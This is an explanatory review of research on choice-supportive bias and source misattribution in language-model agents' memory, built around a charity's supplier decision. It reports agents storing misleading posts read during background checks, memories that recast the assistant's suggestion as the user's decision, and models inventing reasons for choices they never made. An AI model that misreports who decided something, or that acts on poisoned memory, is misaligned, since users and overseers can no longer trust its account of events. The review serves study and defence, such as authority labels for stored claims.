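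Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence, although it added no information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer they could see. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, but they measured confidence and changes of mind within a single conversation, not memory for the options' features. The models they tested are also considerably less capable than current ones.

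One result from Kumaran and colleagues doesn't fit very well with the idea that models treat an answer as evidence that there was a good reason for it. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, the effect disappeared, though by that logic a similar model's answer should have counted for something too. Kumaran and colleagues suggest instead that models are biased towards staying consistent with themselves. An agent might therefore favour a choice that its notes describe as its own, but not one they attribute to a colleague.

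The premise about summaries is less well supported. People seem to keep the gist of a choice and lose the details, but their memories fade, whereas a model writes a summary by following a prompt. A developer can tell it to keep every feature of both suppliers. Written text also tends to keep a feature with the name of its supplier. A summary that drops the words "B had automatic scaling" loses both, so the agent would have to invent the feature again before it could misattribute it.

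For misattribution, the summary has to lose the owner and keep the feature. That could happen in a line like this:

> Compared uptime guarantees, automatic scaling, daily backups and export fees. Chose supplier A as the better fit.

An agent reading this can tell that automatic scaling was discussed and that A was chosen, but not which option offered automatic scaling. This is roughly like the person who remembers that one candidate had a master's degree but not which candidate. How often real systems write such lines is a separate question from whether models can misread them.

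Models learn from human text, in which people who explain a decision usually defend it. But people also write about buyer's remorse and publish reports on decisions that went wrong, so the training text includes plenty of cases where the chosen option was worse. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence that choice matters to a model's output. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its stated attitude then moved in the direction of the essay. It moved much further when the prompt presented the choice of essay as the model's own. The study measured attitudes rather than memory, and Lehr and colleagues leave open how closely the process resembles the human one.

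It is often reasonable to infer that the chosen option was better. If a careful agent chose A and can't recall which option had a certain good feature, the feature may well be more likely to belong to A. This guess becomes harmful when the agent reports it as a memory, because the reader can't tell that it was a guess.

### When the agent has the full log

The most serious objection to the whole argument is that people forget the details of a choice, but an agent may have kept a word-for-word log. If the full log is in its context window, the agent can read that automatic scaling is listed under B and doesn't have to infer it. In that case, the explanation that works best for people predicts no bias.

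This is a good objection, but it applies only when the agent has kept the log, retrieved the right part of it and read it correctly. Kumaran and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with 400 invented cities, listing a latitude for each so that all the relevant facts were in the context window. Gemma still changed its answer less often when it could see its first one, in 17.2% of trials compared with 33.2% when it couldn't.

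However, Gemma's accuracy on this task was only 76%, so having a fact in the context window did not guarantee the model would find it. Results were different when the facts were easy to check. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even, then replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer in 74.5% of trials. A labelled list of twenty features would probably protect an agent better than a long transcript with the same features scattered through it.

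### Explanations that need regret

If agents feel no regret, the regret explanation predicts nothing about them. The same is true of dissonance, if it means discomfort, and of theories that people distort memories to protect their mood. The other explanations don't require feelings. The one-sided comments an agent writes while comparing options are a counterpart to biased encoding, and its summaries are a counterpart to memory for gist.

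So a choice-supportive error by an agent isn't a sign of regret. Lehr told DeSmith, writing for Harvard, that GPT mimics cognitive dissonance "even without intent or self-awareness". A model might reproduce the pattern because it learned from people who did feel regret, but we would then be predicting the error from what the model had learned, not from the regret explanation.

### Predictions

The argument yields four predictions that researchers can test on agents.

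1. An agent's errors will favour the option recorded as chosen, even if the record is wrong. A researcher could take the summary with the unlabelled features, change "chose supplier A" to "chose supplier B" in half the copies, and ask new sessions which supplier offered what. In people, a false belief competes with whatever they remember of the real choice. A new session has only the record, so the errors should switch sides with it. If they favour A in both versions, something other than the recorded choice is responsible.

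2. The errors will extend to features that nobody ever stored. Asked whether either supplier included a free domain name, an agent that guesses should credit it to the chosen one more often. This prediction is less secure than the first, because the human results disagree. Henkel and Mather found as much bias for new features as for old ones, but Benney and Henkel found the tendency to credit good features to the chosen option only for old ones.

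3. The bias will be weaker for assigned options. Here the wording of the record should matter. If it says that the charity drew lots and got A, the agent has no reason to think that A was better. If it says that a consultant picked A to suit the charity's needs, inference from the choice predicts a bias about as strong as for the agent's own decision. Self-consistency predicts little or none, so this comparison could separate the two.

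4. The bias will shrink when the agent retrieves the full detail. With both suppliers' features clearly labelled in the context window, it should fall close to zero, and it should grow again as a researcher removes the labels. If an agent can correctly report who offered each feature when the record omits the choice, but makes errors in A's favour once the record says it chose A, missing detail can't be the cause.

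## Attributing features to the wrong option

In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models a version of the memory test that Henkel and Mather had given students. The models chose between options and then said which option each feature belonged to. Most of them credited too many good features to the options they had chosen, as people do. Unlike the students, the models could still see every feature when they answered.

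### A memory test with the features in view

Each model received five pairs of options, with ten features per option, and picked one option from each pair. The features were short phrases such as "very comfortable seats" and "unidentified rattling sound", and the prompt didn't label them as good or bad. Then, in the same conversation, the researchers gave the model a list that mixed these features with new ones and asked it to attribute them.

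All hundred features were in the context window, so this test involved no memory store or retrieval. A model that read the features correctly would have made no mistakes. Zhuang and colleagues call the errors "contextual hallucination", meaning that the model's output contradicts text in its context. No known study has run this test on a persistent store, with an agent choosing in one session and answering from its notes in another.

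The models differed more on bad features than on good ones. The GPT models tended to attribute bad features to their chosen option too, which isn't choice-supportive. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was more biased than people, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. Larger models were generally less biased than smaller ones in the same family.

Prediction 4 was that the bias would fall close to zero once an agent had both options' features, clearly labelled, in its context window, but for most of these models it didn't. The experiment had no condition in which the features were missing, so it doesn't show whether including them reduced the bias or by how much.

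Prediction 2, that the errors would extend to features nobody had presented, had less support. Most models correctly identified these features as new, and the exceptions were mainly small models. However, the test was easy because the models had the full list in view and could check that, for example, a free domain name wasn't on it. A model in a session with only a two-line summary could not make that check.

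### How much of it was guessing

A follow-up paper, *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), repeated the test 50 times on each of four models and reported their accuracy. These are the results for good features.

| Model | Correct, chosen option (c) | Correct, rejected option (r) | Difference | Implied d | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
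| GPT-4o-mini | .661 | .340 | .321 | .00 | .66 |
| GPT-4o | .560 | .440 | .120 | .00 | .56 |
| Qwen3-235B | .863 | .793 | .070 | .66 | .60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .871 | .814 | .057 | .69 | .59 |

The last two columns apply the source-memory model from the previous section, in which d is the probability of knowing a feature's source and g is the probability that a guess favours the chosen option. If we assume that the models recognised every old feature as old, then:

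c = d + (1 − d)g

r = d + (1 − d)(1 − g)

Adding the two lines gives d = c + r − 1, and subtracting them gives c − r = (1 − d)(2g − 1).

On this reading, the four models differed mainly in how often they had to guess. When they did guess, they favoured their own choice at similar rates, between 56% and 66% of the time. Qwen3's guesses favoured its choice slightly more than GPT-4o's did, but its overall bias was smaller because it identified the source of about two thirds of the features without guessing. We would expect this from the argument about missing detail, although here the detail was in the context window and the models failed to use it.

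The GPT figures are hard to believe, though. If d is zero, GPT-4o-mini attributed 66% of the good features to its chosen option, regardless of which option had them. GPT-4o was right exactly half the time about a list it could see, whereas Henkel and Mather's students got 60% of the good features right after two days. The scoring may partly explain this. The follow-up describes its accuracy differences as normalised, which might have forced each pair of GPT figures to add up to 1, but the pairs for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 add up to much more. The bias in those two models is smaller but easier to trust.

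### What fine-tuning and prompts changed

The follow-up was meant to remove the bias by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. In 2,000 examples, a model evaluated the same feature once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. Another 500 had it practice answering from the stated facts. After training, the difference for good features fell from .321 to −.068 in GPT-4o-mini, and to .028 or less in the other three models.

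The abstract reports improvements of 81.5% in the memory test and 94.3% in a second test, described below, but the introduction gives 83.7% and 94.7%. The abstract's figures average all four models, while the introduction's match the results for GPT-4o-mini alone. The paper also describes a fall in the bias for bad features from 0.035 to 0.001 as a 60.7% improvement, when it is about 97%.

A more serious problem is that accuracy fell after fine-tuning. Before it, Qwen3 correctly placed 86% of the good features of chosen options and 79% of those of rejected options. Afterwards, it placed only 51% and 49% correctly. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 87% and 81% to about 50% on both. So the bias disappeared in these two models because they misplaced about half of the features, even though the paper says the method preserved factual accuracy.

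The training lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, by only about one percentage point, so it didn't damage them in general. It is unclear why recall collapsed, since training on either set of examples alone left both models about 80% accurate or better. A charity checking whether supplier B offered automatic scaling is better off with an agent that slightly favours A but is right four times in five than with an impartial one that is right half the time.

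Zhuang and colleagues also tried four kinds of prompt. By their measure, asking for step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3's bias about six times as large, and a counterfactual prompt made DeepSeek-R1's about ten times as large. Counterfactual prompts generally ask a model to consider an alternative, such as having picked the other option. The researchers don't explain either increase.

The percentages are so large partly because both models started with very little bias, so even modest changes look enormous in relative terms. They also partly reflect the measure, which averages the sizes of the accuracy gaps for good and bad features, regardless of direction. With the counterfactual prompt, DeepSeek-R1 correctly placed fewer than 30% of the rejected options' features, good or bad, down from more than 80% before. If it gave those features to the chosen options, it attributed both B's automatic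 scaling and B's export fee to A, which is a serious failure of recall but doesn't favour A.

The raw score described earlier keeps track of direction. With the chosen option as A, and if every wrong answer names the other option, it works out as:

raw score = (c − r for good features) − (c − r for bad features)

If every wrong answer is "new" instead, the score is half as large. The next table uses the first assumption.

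| Model | No remedy | Step-by-step reasoning | Counterfactual prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .225 | .117 | .143 | −.068 |
| GPT-4o | .120 | .088 | .076 | .010 |
| Qwen3-235B | .068 | .124 | .152 | .029 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .098 | .083 | −.011 | .009 |

By this score, the two prompts made the errors more choice-supportive only in Qwen3. They may have led Qwen3 to write more about its choice before answering and then rely on that text instead of the original list, though only the transcripts could confirm this.

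### Judging features instead of recalling them

A model that reads its context perfectly would show no bias in the memory test but might still describe the options unfairly. Zhuang and colleagues therefore designed a second test that didn't depend on recall. One agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features. An evaluating agent with access to the decision then interpreted the neutral features. GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable).

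In the supplier case, a neutral feature might be that both companies have forty employees. An agent could describe A's staff as a close-knit team and B's as too thin. It would still remember both numbers correctly, so the difference is a slanted opinion, not a memory error.

All 19 models in this test interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral features negatively, and most interpreted those of the chosen candidate positively or neutrally. The researchers found the same pattern in four other areas, including healthcare and public policy. The 284 people who took the test averaged 2.11 for their chosen option and −2.17 for the rejected one, a wider gap than many models showed.

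Slanted judgement and wrong attribution can also change independently. In the follow-up, the counterfactual prompt that made DeepSeek-R1's recall much worse almost eliminated its slant. Its slant scores went from 2.07 and −3.30 to 0.00 and −0.01.

One variation bears on prediction 3, that the bias will be weaker when an agent didn't make the choice. Zhuang and colleagues originally told the evaluating agent only that an option "was chosen". When they changed this to "was chosen by you", the average score rose from 2.30 to 3.50 for chosen options and fell from −1.6 to −2.3 for rejected ones. They conclude that a sense of control strengthens the bias, but they report only tests comparing chosen with rejected options within each version of the prompt, and none comparing the two versions. The standard error of the 2.30 was 2.09, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

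The result with the original wording may matter more. The evaluating agent favoured the chosen option even though the prompt didn't say who had chosen it, as inference from the choice predicts.

### Standing by a choice

Other studies find that models stick to their choices. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma was less likely to change its first answer when that answer was visible than when it was hidden. When the supposed adviser gave no answer, Gemma never abandoned a visible answer. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched in 39.2% of trials if its first answer was visible and 85.0% if it was hidden.

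Here Gemma was sticking to a choice, not misremembering the options. Both latitudes were still in the question when it answered again, and its earlier answer, if visible, was shown accurately. Nobody asked it what either option had been like. When Gemma stuck to a wrong latitude, it was mistaken about where the city is, not about what it had read or chosen.

An agent that says "I would choose supplier A again" is showing commitment. It is making a memory error if it says "A had automatic scaling" when that feature belonged to supplier B. Either can occur without the other. An agent might defend A while listing all of B's strengths correctly, or it might remember A as better than it was and still recommend leaving because the price has gone up. A researcher has to ask the agent about features and compare its answers with the log to detect the memory error.

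Some newer models also stick with their choices. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models played a game in which they chose one kind of sea animal and tried to fill a net with it. GPT-5 persisted with its chosen animal more than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much. The game didn't test whether they remembered the animals they hadn't chosen.

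A memory error also requires a choice to remember. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) considers a case where a user tells a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later the user asks for the number, and the model outputs 7. If we run this game many times with no randomness until the last answer, every run is identical up to that point. The last answers can still differ, so the model can't have settled on a different number in each run beforehand.

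If an agent compares two suppliers and its session ends before it writes down a preference, a later session can't remember which one it preferred. If asked, it will in effect choose for the first time, even if it reports the choice as a memory.

### When someone misstates the choice

Prediction 1 was that errors would favour whichever option the record names as chosen, even if the record is wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Fifteen models compared pairs of AI-written responses and picked the better one in each pair. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to explain why that response was better.

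Nine of the models almost always objected to the false statement, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In a pilot with 100 pairs, DeepSeek-V3 accepted the false statement once. It had first picked response B because it steered the discussion towards practical steps. After the false statement, it praised A for being direct and said B introduced "an unnecessary and confusing tangent". Students in Henkel and Mather's study likewise wrote reasons for choices they had never made.

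The models had an advantage over the students because their original answer was still in the conversation, usually with reasons. Wu therefore ran a version in which the models first gave only a label, such as "B". DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six kept objecting almost every time. Models were also more likely to accept the false statement when their initial preference had been weak.

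A decision record that names the choice but not the reasons is somewhat like the bare label, except that Wu's models could also see the two responses. A new session that reads a falsified record has nothing to check it against, so it would presumably accept the false choice almost every time. It is unknown whether it would then attribute the good features to the wrong supplier. Wu counted how often models accepted a false choice, not how they attributed features.

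Wu also found that models can give up their real choices easily. When a user correctly stated which response a model had picked but openly pressed it to change its mind, the thirteen models tested gave way in a median of 91.4% of answers. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma's first answer was hidden and an adviser disagreed, its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as the advice justified. So an agent that abandons supplier A as soon as a user complains hasn't necessarily forgotten why it chose A.

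### Whose choice it was

The ideal test of prediction 3 would have models recall the features of options that someone else had chosen for them. No study has done this, but several have varied whose choice or answer it was and measured something other than recall.

In their essay study, Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore what it had just written about Vladimir Putin and rate him using its broad knowledge. Its ratings after positive and negative essays still differed by 3.2 standard deviations when they had assigned the kind of essay, and by 4.2 when they had told it that it could choose freely. The freedom was limited, since they also told it which kind would be more useful. They had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and differences in quality did not account for the effect.

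In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected that the model is simply responding to the text in its context window. They repeated the basic experiment three times and added a condition in which the user supplied the essay. The ratings still shifted towards whatever the essay argued.

This shows that a model doesn't have to write an essay to be swayed by it. But Cummins and colleagues repeated Lehr's first study, which had no condition where the prompt ordered the model to write a particular essay. Their results therefore don't explain why offering a choice made the shift larger. On that point, they argue more generally that models often respond strongly to arbitrary changes in a prompt. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), the original team said it had never claimed that GPT-4o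 was sentient, and offered new data that it said invalidate the objection.

The objection matters in practice for agents, whoever is right about dissonance. If a model's opinion follows the text in its context window, a note praising supplier A could make an agent favour A even if a colleague wrote the note.

Other experiments find that authorship does matter. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models on tasks such as judging whether code was correct and whether a computer-using agent's actions were safe. The models rated the same action more favourably when it appeared in the conversation as their own. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions by people or other models. This fits the results of a control condition in which Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then switched about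 equally often whether that answer was hidden (31.3%) or visible (33.2%).

These two results support self-consistency over inference from the choice. Zhuang and colleagues' second test supports inference from the choice, since the evaluating agents favoured options that merely "were chosen". All these experiments measured judgements, so they don't show which explanation would hold for recalled features.

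They also put the model's earlier output in the same conversation, or close to it. An agent that reads "I chose supplier A" on 14 April didn't generate that line in its current session. If the preference for one's own work depends on having just produced it, the preference may be much weaker for six-week-old notes, and any remaining bias would have to come from what the notes contain.

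## Losing track of who said or decided something

Notes can list both suppliers' features correctly and still be wrong about where a piece of information came from. On 3 March the agent wrote that it had accepted A's weaker uptime guarantee because the site could be down for a few hours without harm. Suppose the agent had assumed this, and nobody at the charity had said it. On 14 April it tells the director, "You said short outages would be fine."

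Misattribution in the broader sense includes mix-ups between speakers as well as between options. For example, an agent may remember a statement correctly, and the statement may be true, but attribute it to a charity that never made it. An agent can also recall its own suggestion as the user's decision, or a stranger's claim on a forum as an established fact.

Errors like these don't necessarily make the chosen option look better, but they can make an agent less likely to reconsider its choice. The assumption about outages is the weakest part of the case for supplier A, and an agent in a later session has little reason to question it once it seems to come from the charity.

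### How people tell ideas from perceptions

Reality monitoring, a form of source monitoring, is the ability to distinguish memories of things a person perceived from memories of things they imagined. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* summarises the theory that people do this using indirect cues. Memories of real events tend to include more context and sensory detail, while memories of imagined ones tend to include more traces of the thinking that produced them. People also use what they know about the world, so someone who remembers a flying pig can conclude that she imagined it.

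A common test uses pairs of words. In *Reality monitoring impairment in schizophrenia reflects specific prefrontal cortex dysfunction*, participants saw well-known pairs such as "Bacon and Eggs". Some pairs were complete, while others showed only the first letter of the second word, and participants had to think of the rest. Either the participant or the researcher read the pair aloud. Later, participants were given only the first word and had to say whether they had seen or imagined the second, or whether they or the researcher had said it.

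*Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found that people taking such tests mistook imagined items for perceived ones more often than the reverse, regardless of how the researchers presented the items or what participants did while studying them. This may be because people remember too little of the effort of thinking up a word, so it later seems like one they read.

### Six models and lists of word pairs

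Language models should find it easier than people do to keep track of who said something, because software normally labels each message in a conversation as coming from the user, the model or a tool. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six models on word pairs. Each model was given the first word of a pair, then either copied a second word supplied to it or filled in a blank with a word of its own. It also had to judge whether the second word was supplied or its own, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

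They structured the conversation in three ways:

- In the single-turn version, the model completed the pair and judged the source in the same reply.
- In the trial chain, it took the same steps over four successive turns.
- In the episodic chain, it completed a block of 10 or 20 pairs before the researchers asked about any sources. They then showed it only the first word of a pair.

Everything happened within one conversation each time, so the study didn't test a persistent store.

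Anyone can download all six models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, in two sizes, each with and without extra training to work well in compressed form. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

When asked straight away where a word came from, in the single-turn version and the trial chain, all six models identified their own words perfectly. They did worse on supplied words, mainly because they sometimes failed to copy them. The smaller Gemma 3 model got 63.2% of the supplied words wrong in the single-turn version. If a model replaced a supplied word with one of its own and then said the word was its own, it was arguably right, but the scoring counted this as an error. Most models almost always identified the source correctly when they had copied the word correctly.

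The pattern reversed in the episodic chain. Without feedback, the models identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. Random guessing between the two possible answers would give 50% on both, so the models must have leaned towards answering "supplied", which is also how people err.

The source-memory model used earlier can separate knowledge (d) from guessing here too, with g now the probability of guessing "supplied". The models called 76.3% of supplied words and 61.5% of their own words supplied, so:

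0.763 = d + (1 − d)g

0.615 = (1 − d)g

Subtracting the second line from the first gives d = 0.15, which makes g = 0.72. On average, the models identified the source without guessing about one time in seven, and they guessed "supplied" in nearly three quarters of the other cases.

The models varied widely around that average. Llama 3.3 told the sources apart fairly well, while most of the others were close to chance. In 376 of 400 conversations, the compressed version of the larger Gemma model labeled all of its own words as supplied.

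Ranjan and colleagues also tried telling the models after each answer whether they had been right. The gap between supplied words and the models' own words disappeared, with both at about 57%, but the models didn't get better at identifying sources overall. With feedback, Llama 3.3 became more accurate in the shorter conversations, while the smaller Gemma model started getting sources wrong more often than if it had guessed.

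Asking an agent whether it is sure might not help either. In the episodic chain, the models were, on average, as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) found a similar problem in a more unusual setting, where researchers linked a model directly to another agent's internal memory instead of passing it text. When the linked memory was only a copy of its own, the receiving model still reported foreign content in 93.9% of answers, almost as often as when the memory came from a partner.

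### What the lean would do to a decision record

If an agent makes the same kind of error about its decisions, it will tend to recall its own guesses as things the user told it. The April session would then assume the charity had agreed to short outages. It might save an entry such as "Client confirmed that short outages are acceptable", and a session in May might use that entry to justify moving to a plan with an even weaker guarantee.

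The agent could also make the opposite error and recall the charity's $500 limit as its own rough estimate, in which case it might exceed the limit. The episodic chain suggests that this would happen less often, but inventing a single word is very different from making an assumption while choosing a supplier. Nobody has run the test with reasons or decisions instead of words.

The models are also old. Google and Meta released them between December 2024 and April 2025, and the strongest current models are far more capable. Llama 3.3 did so much better than the others that the average is a poor guide even to models of that generation. Ranjan and colleagues guess from one model, Llama 4, that performance depends on how much of a model is active at once. Llama 4 is the largest of the six but uses only part of its network for each word, and it did no better than some smaller models.

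The set-up may also have made the task harder, because the researchers left the maximum context length at their software's default setting. If a conversation grew longer than that, the software may have dropped the earliest pairs, and the model would have had to guess. The feedback messages made this more likely by lengthening the conversation.

A current model with the whole transcript in its context window would probably do much better, because it could check who wrote each message. But even a more capable model can't check this if its notes no longer record who said what, so studies of what agents write into memory are more relevant to a charity asking about its supplier six weeks later.

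### What agents pick up in the background

Some personal agents keep working while their user is away. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building them, wakes an agent at intervals to check things like email and news feeds. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which these checks ran in the same session as the user's conversation. The agent could therefore read something the user never saw and later save it alongside what the user had said.

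The researchers built a closed copy of a social network for agents and put misleading posts on it. The posts recommended software versions with known security holes, favoured flawed financial products, or cited academic papers that didn't exist. None contained hidden commands to the agent. Five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during background checks. They then did ordinary tasks, and in most conditions the user asked them to save what they had learned. Finally, the researchers opened a new session and asked for advice on the same subject.

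| What the agent read | User's request to save | Saved the claim | Followed it in a new session | Followed it with web search available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One misleading post | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One misleading post | Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| One misleading post | Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| One misleading post | Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
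| One misleading post | Review the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |
| Same post among 19 harmless ones | Review the whole session | 28.9% | 17.8% | 11.1% |

The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per row (five agents on nine scenarios), so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. When the agents saved nothing, they never gave the bad advice, so the influence in later sessions must have come through the memory store. Mixing the post with harmless ones weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

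In a separate test within a single session, agreement among the comments influenced the agents more than whether a moderator had written the post. The agent with a sceptical personality was much harder to mislead than the others.

Zhang and colleagues compare this with the sleeper effect, in which a message from an unreliable source keeps influencing people after they forget where it came from. The comparison may be apt, but they counted saved claims and bad advice, not how often the agent forgot a source. An agent could note that "a forum post recommends this version", remember the source, and still follow the recommendation. The results also cover only one small model and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, which its developers have since changed.

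### Authority collapse

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of sources directly in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. When a model first turns a conversation into stored entries, a step they call consolidation, it can keep a claim but drop the information about its source that limited how an agent could use the claim. They call this "authority collapse".

Researchers added the same claim to 50 customer-service conversations in two ways. In one version, the user says, "My home city is Asterhaven." In the other, the user asks about cancellation rules, and the search result mentions a third-party report that the user's home city is Asterhaven, which the user never confirms. Given the second version and a short, neutral instruction to extract useful information, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "The user's home city is Asterhaven."

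There were 350 pairs of conversations, covering seven kinds of claim. The researchers ran them through seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using seven sets of instructions for writing memories. Five of the sets came from real memory products such as Mem0 and Letta and were adapted to a common format.

Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, though a single error in 350 conversations was enough for a combination to count. The one exception, GPT-5.5 with an older set of Mem0 instructions, avoided the error by storing none of the unconfirmed claims. Across all 49, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, kept 8.2% with their source, and stored 17.8% as if they had better authority than they did. When a model kept an unconfirmed claim, it overstated the claim's authority about two times in three.

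The rates varied a lot with the kind of claim. These are five of the seven:

| In the conversation | In memory | Share of all cases | Share of cases where the model kept the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party's report about the user | A fact about the user | 39.1% | 71.5% |
| A procedure from an outside source | A standing rule | 34.2% | 85.5% |
| The assistant's suggestion | The user's decision | 13.0% | 47.4% |
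| An outside suggestion | The user's preference | 3.3% | 20.7% |
| An option that a tool reported | The user's decision or intention | 2.4% | 70.2% |

The conversations most like a decision record are those in which the assistant proposed a lasting choice and the user neither accepted nor repeated it. When a model stored the proposal, it presented it as the user's own decision almost half the time. An agent might similarly suggest supplier A to a charity, get no reply, write "The charity chose supplier A" in its notes, and from then on defend a decision that nobody had made.

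The instructions strongly affected how well models tracked a claim's source and authority. One of the seven sets prohibited recording where information came from, so models usually lost the source. In a further test, the researchers forced models to keep the claim by marking it in the conversation, and the models misstated its authority in 55.8% of all cases. When the instructions also required models to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user had agreed, the rate fell to 9.9%, and models kept about as many claims as before.

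Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in the models themselves, but their figures suggest that this depends on the model. The extra instructions cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 56.3% to 0.6%, but GPT-5.4 mini's only from 54.6% to 29.7%.

### Authority labels

The researchers' remedy is to store a label with each entry. "Authorized" means the user said it. "Attested" means it came from the assistant, so it can't establish what the user wants. "Unendorsed" means it came from a tool, and the agent must get confirmation before acting on it.

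The first test of labels gave models a ready-made memory and a request that left out a detail, such as the user's home city. The model could fill in the detail from memory or ask the user for it.

| What the model saw | Acted on an unconfirmed claim | Acted correctly on a confirmed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
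| Claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two figures in the first row had to be about the same, because the models saw identical text in both cases. The second row is more worrying, because the models still acted on the claim 40.5% of the time when the memory recorded that it came from a third party. An accurate note about the source is therefore not enough to make an agent treat the claim with care.

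Labels worked much better than sources given in plain words. But only the prompts with labels explained what each label allowed the agent to do, and some of the improvement may have come from those rules.

In the full test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote memories from the original conversations, and another model, Qwen3.7-Max, identified the message each memory came from. A simple program then labelled each memory by who had sent that message. The agent acted on unconfirmed claims in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without the labels and in none with them. Its success on properly authorised tasks barely changed, from 139 of 350 to 140.

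This is a strong result, although given the statistical uncertainty, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%. The system also showed the agent every stored memory each time, which ruled out retrieval errors. The test measured what the agent did and didn't check whether it could correctly say who had told it something.

Labels also need to be added while the conversation is still available. Qwen3.7-Max could trace each memory to a message because it had the whole conversation. A system working six weeks later from the notes alone would have had no messages to check. For the supplier decision, a label added on 3 March would have marked the assumption about outages as the agent's own. In the April session, the agent would then have known to ask the charity before relying on it.

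Later rewriting can still remove a label or make it useless. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that if a summary takes the lowest trust label among its sources, a single untrusted item makes the whole summary untrusted. Zhan and colleagues tried a similar rule, giving every memory the most restrictive label in the conversation. The agent made no unauthorised changes, but it also completed none of the authorised tasks.

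Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim. Even the two-line supplier summary would need this, because no single source label would be right for all of it. "A fits the budget and has 24-hour phone support" combines a limit set by the charity with a feature that the agent presumably read about on A's website, and "B was too expensive" is the agent's own judgement.

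## Distorted facts in rewritten records

A decision record can correctly name supplier B's website as the source of B's price and still contain the wrong price. If a model changes $640 to "about $700" while rewriting its notes, the agent will later overstate B's price. Psychologists have studied this kind of error, fact distortion, much less than misattribution. Several recent experiments measure how language models change facts when they write and rewrite memory, but nearly all of those facts are about users, not about options an agent chose between.

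### Numbers people recall after choosing

In three of the experiments that Lind and colleagues reviewed, students decided whether a woman or a man should have the only available operation. Marks on printed scales showed each patient's age, survival time without surgery, chance of surviving the operation, chance of living another five years, and expected quality of life. Later the students tried to reproduce the marks on blank copies of the scales.

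In the first experiment, 55 of the 64 students chose the woman. Her age was marked at 20 and the man's at 30, and being younger counted in a patient's favour. Later, the students who had chosen her put her age at about 18 and a half on average and left the man's almost unchanged.

People filling in a scale from memory also tend to place their marks too close to the middle, whatever they chose. To allow for this, the researchers placed some of the original marks at the same point on different scales. The woman's chance of living five years and the man's chance of surviving the operation were both 25%. Students who had chosen the woman recalled her figure as about 37% and his as about 30%. Both figures moved towards the middle, but the one that supported their choice moved more than twice as far.

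Lind and colleagues report that the distortion was stronger for features that conflicted with the choice than for the feature that mattered most in making it. If agents made the same kind of error, they would be more likely to misremember supplier A's uptime guarantee than its price. The agent might recall A's 99.5% guarantee as 99.9% and still recall the $410 price correctly.

The students had every figure in front of them when they decided, so the researchers argued that the distortion must have come afterwards. But DeKay and colleagues attribute the memory errors in their apartment experiments to how people took in the information before choosing, not to a later process that favoured the chosen apartment.

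Even with the number in view, a student can read 25% correctly and already think of it as fairly good odds before choosing. The surgery researchers didn't compare students' recall with what they had thought of each figure beforehand. When Falco and colleagues made that comparison for exact numbers, the earlier ratings predicted the errors and the final choice added nothing detectable. In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) also found more distortion before a decision than after it, though they measured how people interpreted information, not how they remembered it. Some of the error probably starts before the choice, but the surgery results don't rule out more developing later.

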